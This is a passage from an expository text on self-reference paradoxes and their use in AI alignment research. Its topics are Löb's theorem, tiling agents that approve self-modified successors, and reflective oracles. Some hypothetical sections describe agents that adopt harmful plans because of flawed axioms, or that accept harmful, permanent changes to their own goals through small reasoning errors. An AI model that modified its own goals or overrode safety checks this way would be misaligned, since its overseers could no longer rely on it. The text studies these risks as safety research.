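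The table contains no contradiction because, at worst, each remark reverses the truth value of the other, and two reversals cancel out. But a contradiction can arise if Bob instead reports "Everything Alice reports is true", as Nixon does about a man named Jones in another of Kripke's examples. If both of Alice's delivery reports are true and only one of Bob's two is, then Alice's remark is true if and only if Bob's is false, and his is true if and only if hers is. If both of Bob's delivery reports had been false, both remarks would simply be true. So whether the reports are paradoxical can depend on whether a parcel arrived. The original remark can also cause a contradiction if three agents make it in a circle, each about the next, and each has one true and one false delivery report.

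Kripke concludes that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" can remove the bad sentences and keep the good ones. Ordinary statements about truth are *risky* because they become paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable enough. A specification has this problem if it includes an axiom that a report is true if and only if things are as it states. The axiom may be consistent with the agents' current reports but inconsistent with later ones.

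Assigning levels in advance removes the risk of paradox, but it requires speakers to know things they usually don't. Someone who says that all of Nixon's statements are false has to choose a level above every one of them. If Nixon called Dean a liar, the level of that statement depends on what Dean said, and the levels of Dean's statements may depend on what someone else said. If the speaker chooses too low a level, the claim doesn't cover all of Nixon's statements. Kripke thinks a statement's level should depend on what the people it is about have in fact said, and he develops a theory of truth in which it does. He acknowledges that anyone who wants this must apparently also accept sentences that risk being paradoxical.

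The same difficulty affects knowledge. Suppose Alice knows that Bob knows everything she knows, and Bob knows the same about her. Each piece of knowledge should cover the other, but levels allow at most one of them to do so.

### Letting the context set the level

Some defenders of levels reply that "true" is ambiguous and that the context determines its level. Kripke considers a version in which speakers attach an unspoken number to the word, and rejects it because speakers do not know which number they need. Tyler Burge avoids this objection in *Semantical Paradox* (1979) by treating "true" like "now". A person can use "now" correctly without knowing what time it is, and on Burge's view the context likewise sets the level of "true" without the speaker having to choose it.

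One argument for this view uses what Gaifman (1992) calls the strong liar. Suppose line 1 on a page reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true". Someone who concludes that this sentence is neither true nor false must also conclude that the sentence on line 1 is not true. The second conclusion seems correct, even though it repeats line 1 word for word. According to Burge, "true" has a higher level in the conclusion than on line 1, so the two statements differ.

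The reply works for ordinary remarks but not for statements about all levels together. "None of Bob's reports is true at any level" quantifies over the levels. A language that allowed this could also form "This sentence is not true at any level", which brings the paradox back. A formal specification also has no context to set the levels, so whoever writes it would have to include rules that compute each level from the reports filed. The level of Alice's remark, and so its meaning, might then change whenever Bob files another report.

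### Sentences for which the predicate is safe

In 1986, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed keeping a single knowledge predicate but restricting the assumptions about it. A sentence is *regular* if K occurs in it only in front of the quotation of a regular formula, never in front of a variable or a calculation such as s(m). The sentence κ is not regular. Bolander states the result as the theorem that, when φ and ψ are regular, A1–A4 for knowledge are consistent with arithmetic, and so are A2–A6 for belief.

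Bolander's proof turns the problem into a set of rules like those discussed under stratification. Each sentence gets its own fact, and the rules derive the facts for complex sentences from those for simpler ones:

- "φ and ψ" holds if φ holds and ψ holds;
- "not φ" holds if φ does not hold;
- "some x satisfies φ" holds if φ holds of something the language can name;
- "Alice knows φ" holds if φ is regular and φ holds.

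If we start from a regular sentence, every step leads to a simpler sentence or removes one "Alice knows". The steps must end, so the rules determine the truth of every regular sentence from the bottom up. The last rule would lead from "Alice knows κ" back to κ through a negation, but it does not apply because κ is not regular.

In the resulting model, Alice knows every regular truth, so the model proves consistency but is a poor picture of a real agent. Des Rivières and Levesque's own proof translates regular sentences into modal logic. This suggests that regular sentences exclude claims about "everything Bob knows", which modal operators could not express in the first place. Regular sentences do include "Alice knows Mike's telephone number", which means that for some x she knows that Mike's number is x. But Bolander gives an example that is not regular, in which a user believes that a system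 utters only what it believes. A specification can still include this sentence, but if the user then hears the system announce that the train is late, the restricted A3 does not let the user conclude that the system believes it.

Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus enlarged the safe class in 1998 by adding a predicate P that picks out certain sentences and allowing statements about every x for which P(x) holds. An author can then write "Alice knows everything Bob knows", as long as "everything" covers only sentences that satisfy P. In Bolander's model, these are exactly the regular sentences. The new statement is not regular, which in effect brings back two levels. It does not cover itself, so if Bob knows it, it does not imply that Alice does too.

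Bolander also allows K(x) without P, as long as K(x) isn't inside a negation. This permits "Bob knows something on the list" but not "Bob knows everything on the list", because Bolander's language expresses "every" as "there is none that does not", which puts K(x) inside a negation.

### Quantifying over propositions

The remaining reply returns to operators and adds the quantifiers over propositions discussed in connection with goals. "Alice knows everything Bob knows" becomes

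∀p ([Bob] p → [Alice] p).

This language has no levels, and p can stand for any proposition. The sentence κ does not arise, because constructing it relied on names for sentences, which this language doesn't need.

Operators are not safe by themselves, however. Grim argues that using them is not enough to escape the Knower, and Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, that modal logics are on no firmer ground than first-order ones when given the same means of self-reference. A noticeboard provides such means. Let q be the proposition that Alice knows nothing the board displays:

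∀p (Displays(p) → ¬[Alice] p).

Suppose the board displays only q. If Alice knew q, then q would be true, and so she would not know it. This is a contradiction, so she doesn't know q, and q is true. Now suppose she also knows that the board displays only q. If she knows that knowledge is always true and can follow this argument, she can conclude q. She then knows q, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that she doesn't.

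The logic therefore proves that Alice does not know what the board displays, even if she looks at it closely. Like Prior's theorem about goals, this result only rules out a possibility, but adding an axiom that agents know what is on any board in front of them produces a contradiction.

The language also cannot express facts about wording. An author can use it to state that Alice knows a proposition, but not that she accepts one sentence and rejects another that expresses the same proposition, or that she has signed every sentence in a contract. The author can add names for sentences and a relation "sentence s expresses proposition p", but Prior's theorem then applies to these sentences as it did to the one on the whiteboard, so the author can no longer guarantee that every sentence expresses exactly the proposition it seems to.

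## Levels of trust between an agent and its successors

"Theory T proves the sentence x" is a predicate of sentences, like the knowledge predicate in the Knower, and any language with elementary arithmetic can define it without levels. The Knower's contradiction does not follow, because it requires T to prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if T proves it, and T cannot do this. This limit keeps T consistent, but it is a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to replace itself with a new version that does the same.

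Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They study agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest way around the obstacle is a series of levels, in which each agent relies on a stronger theory than its successor does. These levels serve a different purpose from the ones that block Russell's paradox, because the specification of such an agent can be consistent without them.

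### What a theory cannot prove about its own proofs

Let T be a theory that includes elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence that states "T proves φ".

- *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*: if T is consistent, T does not prove that T is consistent.
- *Löb's theorem*: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T also proves φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. T therefore proves its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

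The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, since checking a given proof is a finite calculation. T also proves □φ → □□φ. Finally, T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The construction that produced the Knower sentence also produces a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

The following argument uses only what T can prove:

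1. Suppose □L. Then □(□L → φ), because L implies □L → φ. We also have □□L. Together these give □φ. So □L → □φ.
2. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □L → φ.
3. This is what L states, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

L resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, but because of the box in front of L, φ follows only if T proves □φ → φ.

### Why the agent rejects a copy of itself

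Suppose a program operates the gates of a dam. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it never leads to water flowing over the dam. Installing a new version of the program is also an action, and is safe only if everything the new version does is safe. The new version finds proofs faster but also acts only on proofs in T.

By inspecting the new version's code, the program can prove that, for every action a, if the new version takes a, then □(a is safe). To approve the new version, it has to remove the box. It can't do this by checking the actions one at a time, because it doesn't know which ones the new version will take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this ignorance a requirement, the *Vingean principle*, since a successor whose every choice the agent could predict would hardly be smarter than the agent. The program therefore needs the general statement

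for every action a, □(a is safe) → a is safe.

If T proved this, it would prove every instance, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove each action safe, including keeping the gates shut during a flood. So if T proves only truths about the dam, it does not prove the general statement, and the program cannot approve the new version this way, or even an exact copy of itself.

A designer who is sure that T's theorems are true can add axioms to that effect. This gives a stronger theory, but the new axioms concern only T. If the stronger theory also had axioms stating that its own theorems are true, it would be contradictory, because by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence.

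This failure differs from Russell's contradiction because the dam program's specification can have a model, in which the program operates the gates and refuses upgrades. The program is too cautious, but an axiom of full self-trust would make it approve everything. Types do not remove the problem, because every expression in the argument is well-typed and Löb's theorem also holds for typed logics that include arithmetic.

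### Five levels and four replacements

Let T₀ be T. For each n, let Tₙ₊₁ consist of the axioms of Tₙ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". Tₙ₊₁ also has similar axioms for formulas with a variable, to cover statements about every action. If the axioms of T₀ are true, so are the axioms of every Tₙ. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, trace such series to Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman. They also describe a proposed rule for the proof assistant Nuprl that numbers each use of "φ is provable, therefore φ" and lets a use depend only on uses with lower numbers.

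With five theories, the dam program can go through these versions:

| Version | Acts on proofs in | Can approve successors that act on proofs in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₄ | T₃, T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| 2 | T₃ | T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| 3 | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| 4 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 5 | T₀ | none of these |

Version 1 can prove both that version 2 takes only actions that T₃ proves safe and that whatever T₃ proves is true. These actions may include installing version 3, so version 1 needs no separate argument about version 3. Version 5 can still operate the gates, but it cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₀, so the five levels allow four replacements.

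Version 5 may be able to keep using parts of T₀. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for instance, proves for any fixed finite part of its axioms that a sentence is true if it is provable from that part. But each further successor would then have to use fewer axioms.

Starting with a stronger theory delays the last replacement but doesn't prevent it. An agent can use a single theory that combines the axioms of all the Tₙ and proves each of them sound. Its first successor must still use some particular Tₙ, perhaps with n equal to a million, which limits the number of later replacements. Adding further infinite levels doesn't allow endless replacements, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

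Lower levels also prove less. In one mathematical game, Hercules fights a tree-shaped hydra that grows new heads when he cuts one off. For each height, Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, proves that he defeats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove that he defeats every hydra. The next level up does, because it can prove both that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and that what Peano arithmetic proves is true. So a successor one level down cannot prove some of the agent's theorems, although successors are supposed to be more capable.

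### A series with no last level

Suppose instead that the series never ends. For n = 0, 1, 2, …, let Uₙ have the axioms of T and axioms stating that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. No theory in the series has an axiom about its own soundness, and no agent reaches a last level.

This series is contradictory. Its theories all have the same form, so raising every index by one turns a proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove this. Take any φ that does not mention the theories. U₀ proves that if U₀ proves φ, then U₁ proves φ and so φ is true. By Löb's theorem, U₀ proves φ. As with Yablo's infinite sequence of sentences, the absence of a loop does not prevent a contradiction.

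Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the series by attaching a condition to the axioms. Let Z be a theory too strong for T to prove consistent, such as ZFC if T is Peano arithmetic. The axioms of Uₙ now state:

*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in Z, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true.*

If Z is consistent, T can verify the condition for any particular n by calculation, so each theory still justifies trust in the next. But T can't prove that the condition holds for every n, as the argument about raising indices would require.

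To show that the repaired series is consistent, suppose U₀ proves a contradiction. Then one of its axioms is false. T's axioms are true, so the false one must be a conditional. A conditional is false only if its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so 0 does not encode a contradiction in Z, and U₁ proves something false. By the same reasoning, U₁ has a false axiom, so 1 does not encode a contradiction in Z either, and so on for every number. Hence Z is consistent. This argument can be carried out in a theory slightly stronger than T. If U₀ did prove a contradiction, that theory could prove that it did, and hence that Z is consistent, but Z is too strong for that theory to prove its consistency.

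U₀ is flawed because it proves that Z is inconsistent. U₀ can prove that if the condition held for every n, raising indices would work again and produce a contradiction. It therefore proves that some n encodes a contradiction in Z. An agent that relied on U₀ with ZFC as Z might adopt the plan "search for a contradiction in ZFC, and open the gates when the search ends", because it can prove that the search ends, even though hardly any mathematician expects it to.

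The false theorem is less of a problem for claims that something *never* happens. If water flows over the dam at some step, and each step is computable, T can prove this with a calculation up to that step. A consistent theory that includes T therefore can't prove that water never flows over the dam. Since U₀ is consistent, its proofs that something bad never happens are reliable, but its proofs that a plan eventually succeeds may not be.

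### An unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single theory P. It adds to T a name k for a natural number and an axiom for each φ:

*If k > 0 and P proves φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k.*

If T's axioms are true of the natural numbers, then P has a model for every value of k, by induction. When k is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If P has a model in which k is n, everything P proves is true in that model. The new axioms then also hold when k is n + 1, because they require only that P's theorems be true with n in place of k.

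Suppose the dam program takes an action only if P proves that no water will flow over the dam *for the next k steps*. It considers installing a new version with the same rule, which takes one step. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. If k is positive, the axiom guarantees that the new version's actions are safe for k − 1 steps, and the installation step brings the total to k. So the program can approve the new version, which can approve another for the same reason, without any of them moving to a weaker theory.

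We can see from outside that each proof holds for every value of k, so the dam is safe forever. The program cannot draw this conclusion, because P can't even prove that k is positive. It is also unclear what k would mean to an agent that really believed P, since nothing in the agent's surroundings corresponds to it. The levels still decrease, but they do so inside the proofs, where k is a different number at each step.

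### A logic with a copy of itself inside

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented both the stratified approach and a relative of parametric polymorphism for HOL, a typed logic that developed from Church's type theory. They worked in the HOL4 proof assistant and distinguished *outer* HOL, in which they proved theorems, from *inner* HOL, a formalization of the same logic that represents formulas as data. They aimed to prove, in outer HOL, statements of the form "if inner HOL proves its copy of φ, then φ".

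Earlier work had proved in outer HOL that every theorem of inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL. For a given φ, Fallenstein and Kumar's program builds a model in which the inner copy of φ has the same truth value as φ. To build it, the program copies the types and constants that occur in φ into a type μ, whose elements behave like the sets of set theory. If inner HOL proves the copy of φ, the copy is true in this model, and so φ is true.

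One example is the sentence "0 is not the successor of any number". The resulting theorem states that if inner HOL proves this sentence, it is true. The method also works for false sentences. Replacing 0 with 1 makes the sentence false, because 1 is the successor of 0, and the corresponding theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove it.

HOL can't prove such theorems from its own axioms, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of μ is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, meaning that it is uncountable, larger than the power set of anything smaller, and impossible to reach by combining fewer than μ sets that are each smaller than μ. The usual axioms of set theory don't prove that such a cardinal exists, and the same is true of the sets that interpret Lean's universes. The assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists know it well, so there is more reason to trust it than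 an axiom made for this purpose.

The sentence φ must not mention μ. To copy μ into itself, the program would need a set in μ with as many members as μ has elements. By Cantor's theorem, the power set of that set would have more members than μ has elements, which is impossible because all those members are elements of μ. The diagonal argument behind Russell's paradox therefore limits what the inner copy can contain, while Gödel's theorem limits what the logic can prove about that copy.

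### Reusing the assumption

A proof in inner HOL can use only HOL's ordinary axioms, so it can't assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists to justify another inner copy. Fallenstein and Kumar first consider putting the assumption into φ, as "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ". But this φ mentions μ, and the program then produces the impossible condition that μ is smaller than μ. If the sentence uses a different type ν, the theorem can be proved, but outer HOL now has to assume two inaccessible cardinals, one larger than the other, so that inner HOL can assume one. By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL must always assume more than inner HOL does.

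For any number t, write I(t) for the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, with μ as the largest. (I(0) requires only that μ have room for the individuals of HOL.) Fallenstein and Kumar prove a principle of the form:

*If inner HOL proves "if I(t), then φ", then I(t + 1) implies φ.*

With a fixed t, these are the levels of the five-version table again. In *model polymorphism*, t becomes a variable. The idea comes from a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced as work on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works.)

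Fallenstein and Kumar explain the method with an operating system that can replace itself. Let S(t, v) mean that system v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The current system installs v only after receiving a proof in inner HOL of

for every t, if I(t), then S(t, v).

To verify the initial system v₀, we first check that it is safe apart from its updates, which gives S(0, v₀). Now suppose that v₀ installs a successor v. The proof that v₀ received, together with the principle above, shows that I(t + 1) implies S(t, v). So if I(t + 1) holds, every permitted successor is safe for t updates, and v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. Therefore, I(t) implies S(t, v₀) for every t.

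This conclusion has the form that v₀ requires of its successors. At each use of the principle, the assumption about cardinals increases by one and the number of remaining updates decreases by one, so the two changes cancel out. A successor can therefore keep the same mechanism and use the same argument for its own successors. The method gets its name because the proof can use a different model of inner HOL for each t.

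Model polymorphism lessens the asymmetry between outer and inner HOL but does not remove it, because someone still has to accept I(t) for every t from outside. The existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, which is inaccessible and has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size, is a sufficient reason to do so. This is a much stronger assumption, though not unusual in set theory.

The implementation proves both principles automatically, with about 1,800 lines of code for building the copies and models, and derives the set-theoretic axioms from the inaccessible cardinal. The self-replacing operating system is only an illustration. Fallenstein and Kumar left for future work the application of the method to a real self-modifying program, or to a version of HOL4 whose proof checker users could extend.

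### Is proof the right thing to ask for?

When he announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky gave a reason for demanding proofs. If each self-modification has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that at least one of a thousand modifications does so is about 63%. Testing a modification on sample problems always leaves some such chance. With proofs, the risk is mainly that the axioms are false, and if they are true, further modifications add almost no risk. He thinks this reasoning applies better to changes to a program on a computer chip, which behaves very predictably, than to most of the world outside it.

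He also concedes that the paper's agents are very far from realistic AI. He compares them to a program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Nobody could run it, but someone who couldn't describe it would not understand chess well enough to build a practical program. One reader objected that a self-improving system might resemble a national economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions, and that among perhaps ten billion such models, the one in the paper had little chance of being relevant. Yudkowsky replied that even an inadequate formal model lets people state precisely what it cannot do.

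A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about later research on tiling, would rather assume a learning algorithm with a fixed "meta level", which the AI cannot change however capable it otherwise becomes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple case in which every update must leave the proof checker and the rest of the replacement mechanism unchanged. One can then verify the mechanism once, and no series of levels is necessary. The theorem prover Milawa does allow its proof checker to be replaced. It accepts a new one if it receives a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can. This guarantees that the new checker adds no false theorems, without assuming that the old one's theorems are true. The new checker may be faster, but it can't prove anything new.

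### Trust between agents that maximize expected utility

A more basic objection is that an agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that every action of its successor is safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that agents who reason this way would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give theorems of this kind, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

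Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit itself to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid him after heads. A policy of paying gains $45 on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into one that pays. A UDT agent already pays after heads, so it has no reason to modify itself.

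One version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It is easy to prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behavior. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it hardly has a later self to trust. It also has to choose every response in advance, which is not feasible for a powerful agent.

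UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately. Demski and colleagues prove that it doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action under five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | a modification fixes the response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications |
| Fine-grained fairness | fixing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it and then giving the same response |
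| Knowledge of decision procedure | the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but need not know what it will choose |
| Action coordination | the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair of responses |
| Faith in joint argmax | the agent expects at least as much from "whatever response turns out to be part of the best pair" as from the best pair it can name |

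Suppose the dam program can lock in the evening's gate setting in the morning. Opening the gates in the evening is worth 10 and closing them is worth 6. By fairness, locking in "open" is worth 10, the same as choosing it freely in the evening. The program knows it will choose whichever setting is best, and by the last two assumptions it expects at least 10 from that choice. So it gains nothing from the lock, even if it doesn't yet know which setting is best.

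Action coordination excludes cases where UDT 1.0 should modify itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and the second time it knows this is its second choice but has forgotten what it chose first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it presses red, because red is worth $4 on average and green $2. It would prefer an action that pressed green now and also fixed the other choice as green, since that would be worth $10.

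Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Löb's theorem prevented the proof-based agent from proving that its successor's conclusions are true, whereas this agent's confidence in its later choice is largely an assumption. The proof also requires a probability distribution that gives expectations about its own expectations, and they say that a better result would work within a theory of how a distribution can do this without contradiction. The theorem covers only changes to one response of the same agent, so it does not show when an agent should trust a newly designed successor.

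*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript on a personal website with no sign of peer review, weakens this strongest assumption by letting the agent underestimate its later choice by some amount ε. It then proves that a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated choices, the manuscript argues that the error tends to zero *on average* under further assumptions, including that the agent's two responses are statistically independent.

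An error that vanishes on average can still be large from time to time. For example, an error that is as large as possible in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and zero in all others, would occur only seven times in the first million rounds but would never stop recurring. Each time, the agent might prefer a harmful self-modification, and a change to its goals could be permanent. Yudkowsky's demand for proofs was meant to exclude this kind of risk.

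## Allowing self-reference under other controls

An agent can approve a successor one level below itself, but two equal opponents can't each be one level above the other. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and know each other's code. If Ann runs Bob's program to predict his choice, and Bob's program runs hers, neither finishes. They can't both predict correctly by some other means either, because Bob would choose the opposite of whatever Ann chose, and she would foresee this and choose differently. Levels would remove the circularity by letting only one player predict the other, but that player would then always win.

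*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a more general case for self-reference. A real agent is part of the environment it acts on, so a complete model of that environment includes the agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment but is not computable itself, so none of those environments contains AIXI or an equally powerful opponent.

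Defenders of self-reference rely on fixed points. The diagonal argument needs an operation without one, such as negation on the two truth values. If every operation the language can express has a fixed point, the argument no longer yields a contradiction. An author can arrange this without levels, but has to change the truth values or limit the operations.

### Truth in stages

Kripke keeps a single truth predicate and lets some sentences have no truth value. At the start, "true" and "false" apply to nothing. Each later stage applies them to the sentences whose values the earlier stages have settled. "A or B" is true as soon as one part is true, "A and B" is false as soon as one part is false, and "not A" has no value while A has none.

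In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each file two reports about deliveries and a third in which they state that most of the other's reports are false. In one possible case, only one of Alice's delivery reports is true and both of Bob's are false.

1. The delivery reports don't mention truth, so they receive their values first.
2. Two of Bob's three reports are now false. Alice's remark is therefore true, whatever the value of Bob's remark.
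3. Two of Alice's three reports are now true, so Bob's remark is false.

The stage at which each remark receives its truth value acts as its level. That stage depends on what happened to the parcels, and nobody had to assign it in advance. Kripke compares this to standard set theory, which has levels of sets but, unlike type theory, doesn't mark them in its formulas.

No stage withdraws a value that an earlier one gave. Since the language has only countably many sentences, the process eventually stops adding values, though this may take infinitely many stages. The result is a fixed point, at which "φ is true" has the same value as φ, or no value if φ has none. Sentences that receive a value this way are *grounded*, meaning their values ultimately derive from sentences that don't mention truth.

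The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", never gets a value, because it could receive one at some stage only if it already had one. "This sentence is true" doesn't get one either, but one can stipulate at the start that it is true or false and reach a larger fixed point. The liar, however, has no value in any fixed point. If Alice and Bob each have one true and one false delivery report, their remarks have no values in the smallest fixed point, but in some larger ones one remark is true and the other false.

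Excluded middle does not hold in the theory. "The liar is true or not true" has no truth value, and neither does the general law "every sentence is true or not true". When "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", even "every true sentence is true" has no truth value. A specification that uses the theory therefore can't assert as true some general statements that seem obvious.

It also can't state some facts about itself, such as that the liar is not true. Stating this requires a metalanguage, which brings back a second level. Adding a predicate for "has no value" doesn't help, because "This sentence is false or has no value" leads to a contradiction whether it is true, false or without a value. Such arguments are called *revenge* objections, because the terms used to describe the solution produce a new paradox. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) adds the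 practical complaint that, for anyone interested in self-reference, many useful properties end up undefined, not just artificial sentences like the liar.

### Probabilities of one's own probabilities

The draft, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with probability. Let ℙ(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to the sentence φ. The agent's language has its own symbol P for this function, so the agent can also give probabilities to sentences about its probabilities. The *reflection principle* states, for all sentences φ and all fractions a and b:

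if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

The language contains arithmetic, so the construction behind the Knower gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "my probability is below one half":

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < ½.

1. Suppose ℙ(G) is below ½. Then the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below ½, which is what G states. So ℙ(G) = 1, a contradiction.
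2. Suppose ℙ(G) is above ½. Then the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is above ½, and hence that G is false. So ℙ(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. Therefore ℙ(G) = ½. The agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. But it gives only a 50% probability to P(⌜G⌝) being below ½.

The third case is consistent because the principle uses "<". With "≤", we could set both a and b to ½. The agent would then be certain that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly ½, and hence that G is false, which contradicts giving G a probability of ½. With "<", the agent gives up exact knowledge of its own probabilities, though its uncertainty about them is smaller than any positive fraction.

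The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof pairs each coherent assignment of probabilities, A, with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1, for every positive margin, to the statement that P's values are within that margin of A's. This set is never empty, because we can interpret the symbol P as A, and any mixture of two assignments in the set is also in it. By the theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

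The revenge paradox is milder here. Let H be equivalent to "my probability is below 1". If ℙ(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so ℙ(H) would be 1. Hence ℙ(H) = 1, and the agent is certain that it is *not* certain of H. This is consistent, but the agent's belief about itself is false. The error is too small to matter for most purposes, but it matters for a rule such as "open the gates only if you are certain that it is safe", which depends on the difference between certainty and near-certainty.

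ℙ is defined outside the language. No program can compute it or even approximate it to within ¼, because such a program could separate the sentences provable in arithmetic from those refutable in it, which is impossible. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, suspected that the result relies on an unnoticed metalanguage, since nothing shows that the language can define ℙ. The sentence G must have probability ½, which refutes his other guess, that an assignment using only the probabilities 0 and 1 would satisfy the theorem.

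*How to express self-referential probability* instead applies Kripke's construction to probability, which gives some sentences only bounds on their probability. For example, the construction may settle that a probability is at least 0 and at most 1, but not whether it is above 0 or below 1. This avoids the false belief about certainty, but an agent that has to choose an action may need more than bounds.

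### Oracles that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to programs. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it couldn't compute itself. Their oracle accepts a program M and a fraction p, and it answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may toss coins and may query the same oracle. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle follows these rules:

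| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer to (M, p) |
|---|---|
| above p | 1 |
| below p | 0 |
| exactly p | 0 or 1, at random with any odds |

Now suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability above ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above ½, the oracle must always answer 1. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
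- If 1 − q is below ½, the oracle must always answer 0. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, a contradiction.

So q is ½, and M outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. If M's query used 0.7 instead of ½, M would output 1 with probability 0.7, by the same reasoning.

One oracle has to satisfy these rules for all programs at once. To show that one exists, consider tables that list a probability of answering 1 for each query and a probability of outputting 1 for each program. From any table, we get revised tables as follows:

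- A program's new entry comes from working out its next step. If this step is a coin toss, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two programs that may result. If it is a query, the average is weighted by the old entry for that query.
- A query's new entry is 1 if the program's old entry is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p.

A table that is one of its own revisions describes a reflective oracle. The generalized Kakutani theorem guarantees that such a table exists because every table has a revision, any mixture of two revisions of a table is also a revision of it, and limits preserve the relation between tables and revisions. A revision must be free to use any number when the entry equals p, because otherwise the query's entry would jump from 0 to 1 as M's probability passed ½, skipping the value ½ that M requires.

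This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a search procedure. At level k, it chooses probabilities for the first k queries from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, runs the queried programs for k steps, and rejects the choice if the results break a rule. Otherwise it refines the choice at level k + 1, and it backtracks if no refinement passes. Because each level has only finitely many choices and an endless series of acceptable ones exists, the choice at each level eventually stops changing. The probabilities converge to those of a reflective oracle, which is therefore *limit-computable*. A program can compute better and better approximations of it but can't determine how close the current one is.

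No program can compute the oracle's probabilities to within ⅓. If one could, a machine could use that program, instead of querying the oracle, to calculate the oracle's answer about that machine, and then output the opposite. The machine would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate to within ⅓ would show which answer the oracle gives, and the machine's output would make that answer wrong. Leike and colleagues use a similar diagonal argument to show that a reflective oracle can't decide in general whether programs halt.

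### Opponents of equal power

To choose between two actions, an agent can build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

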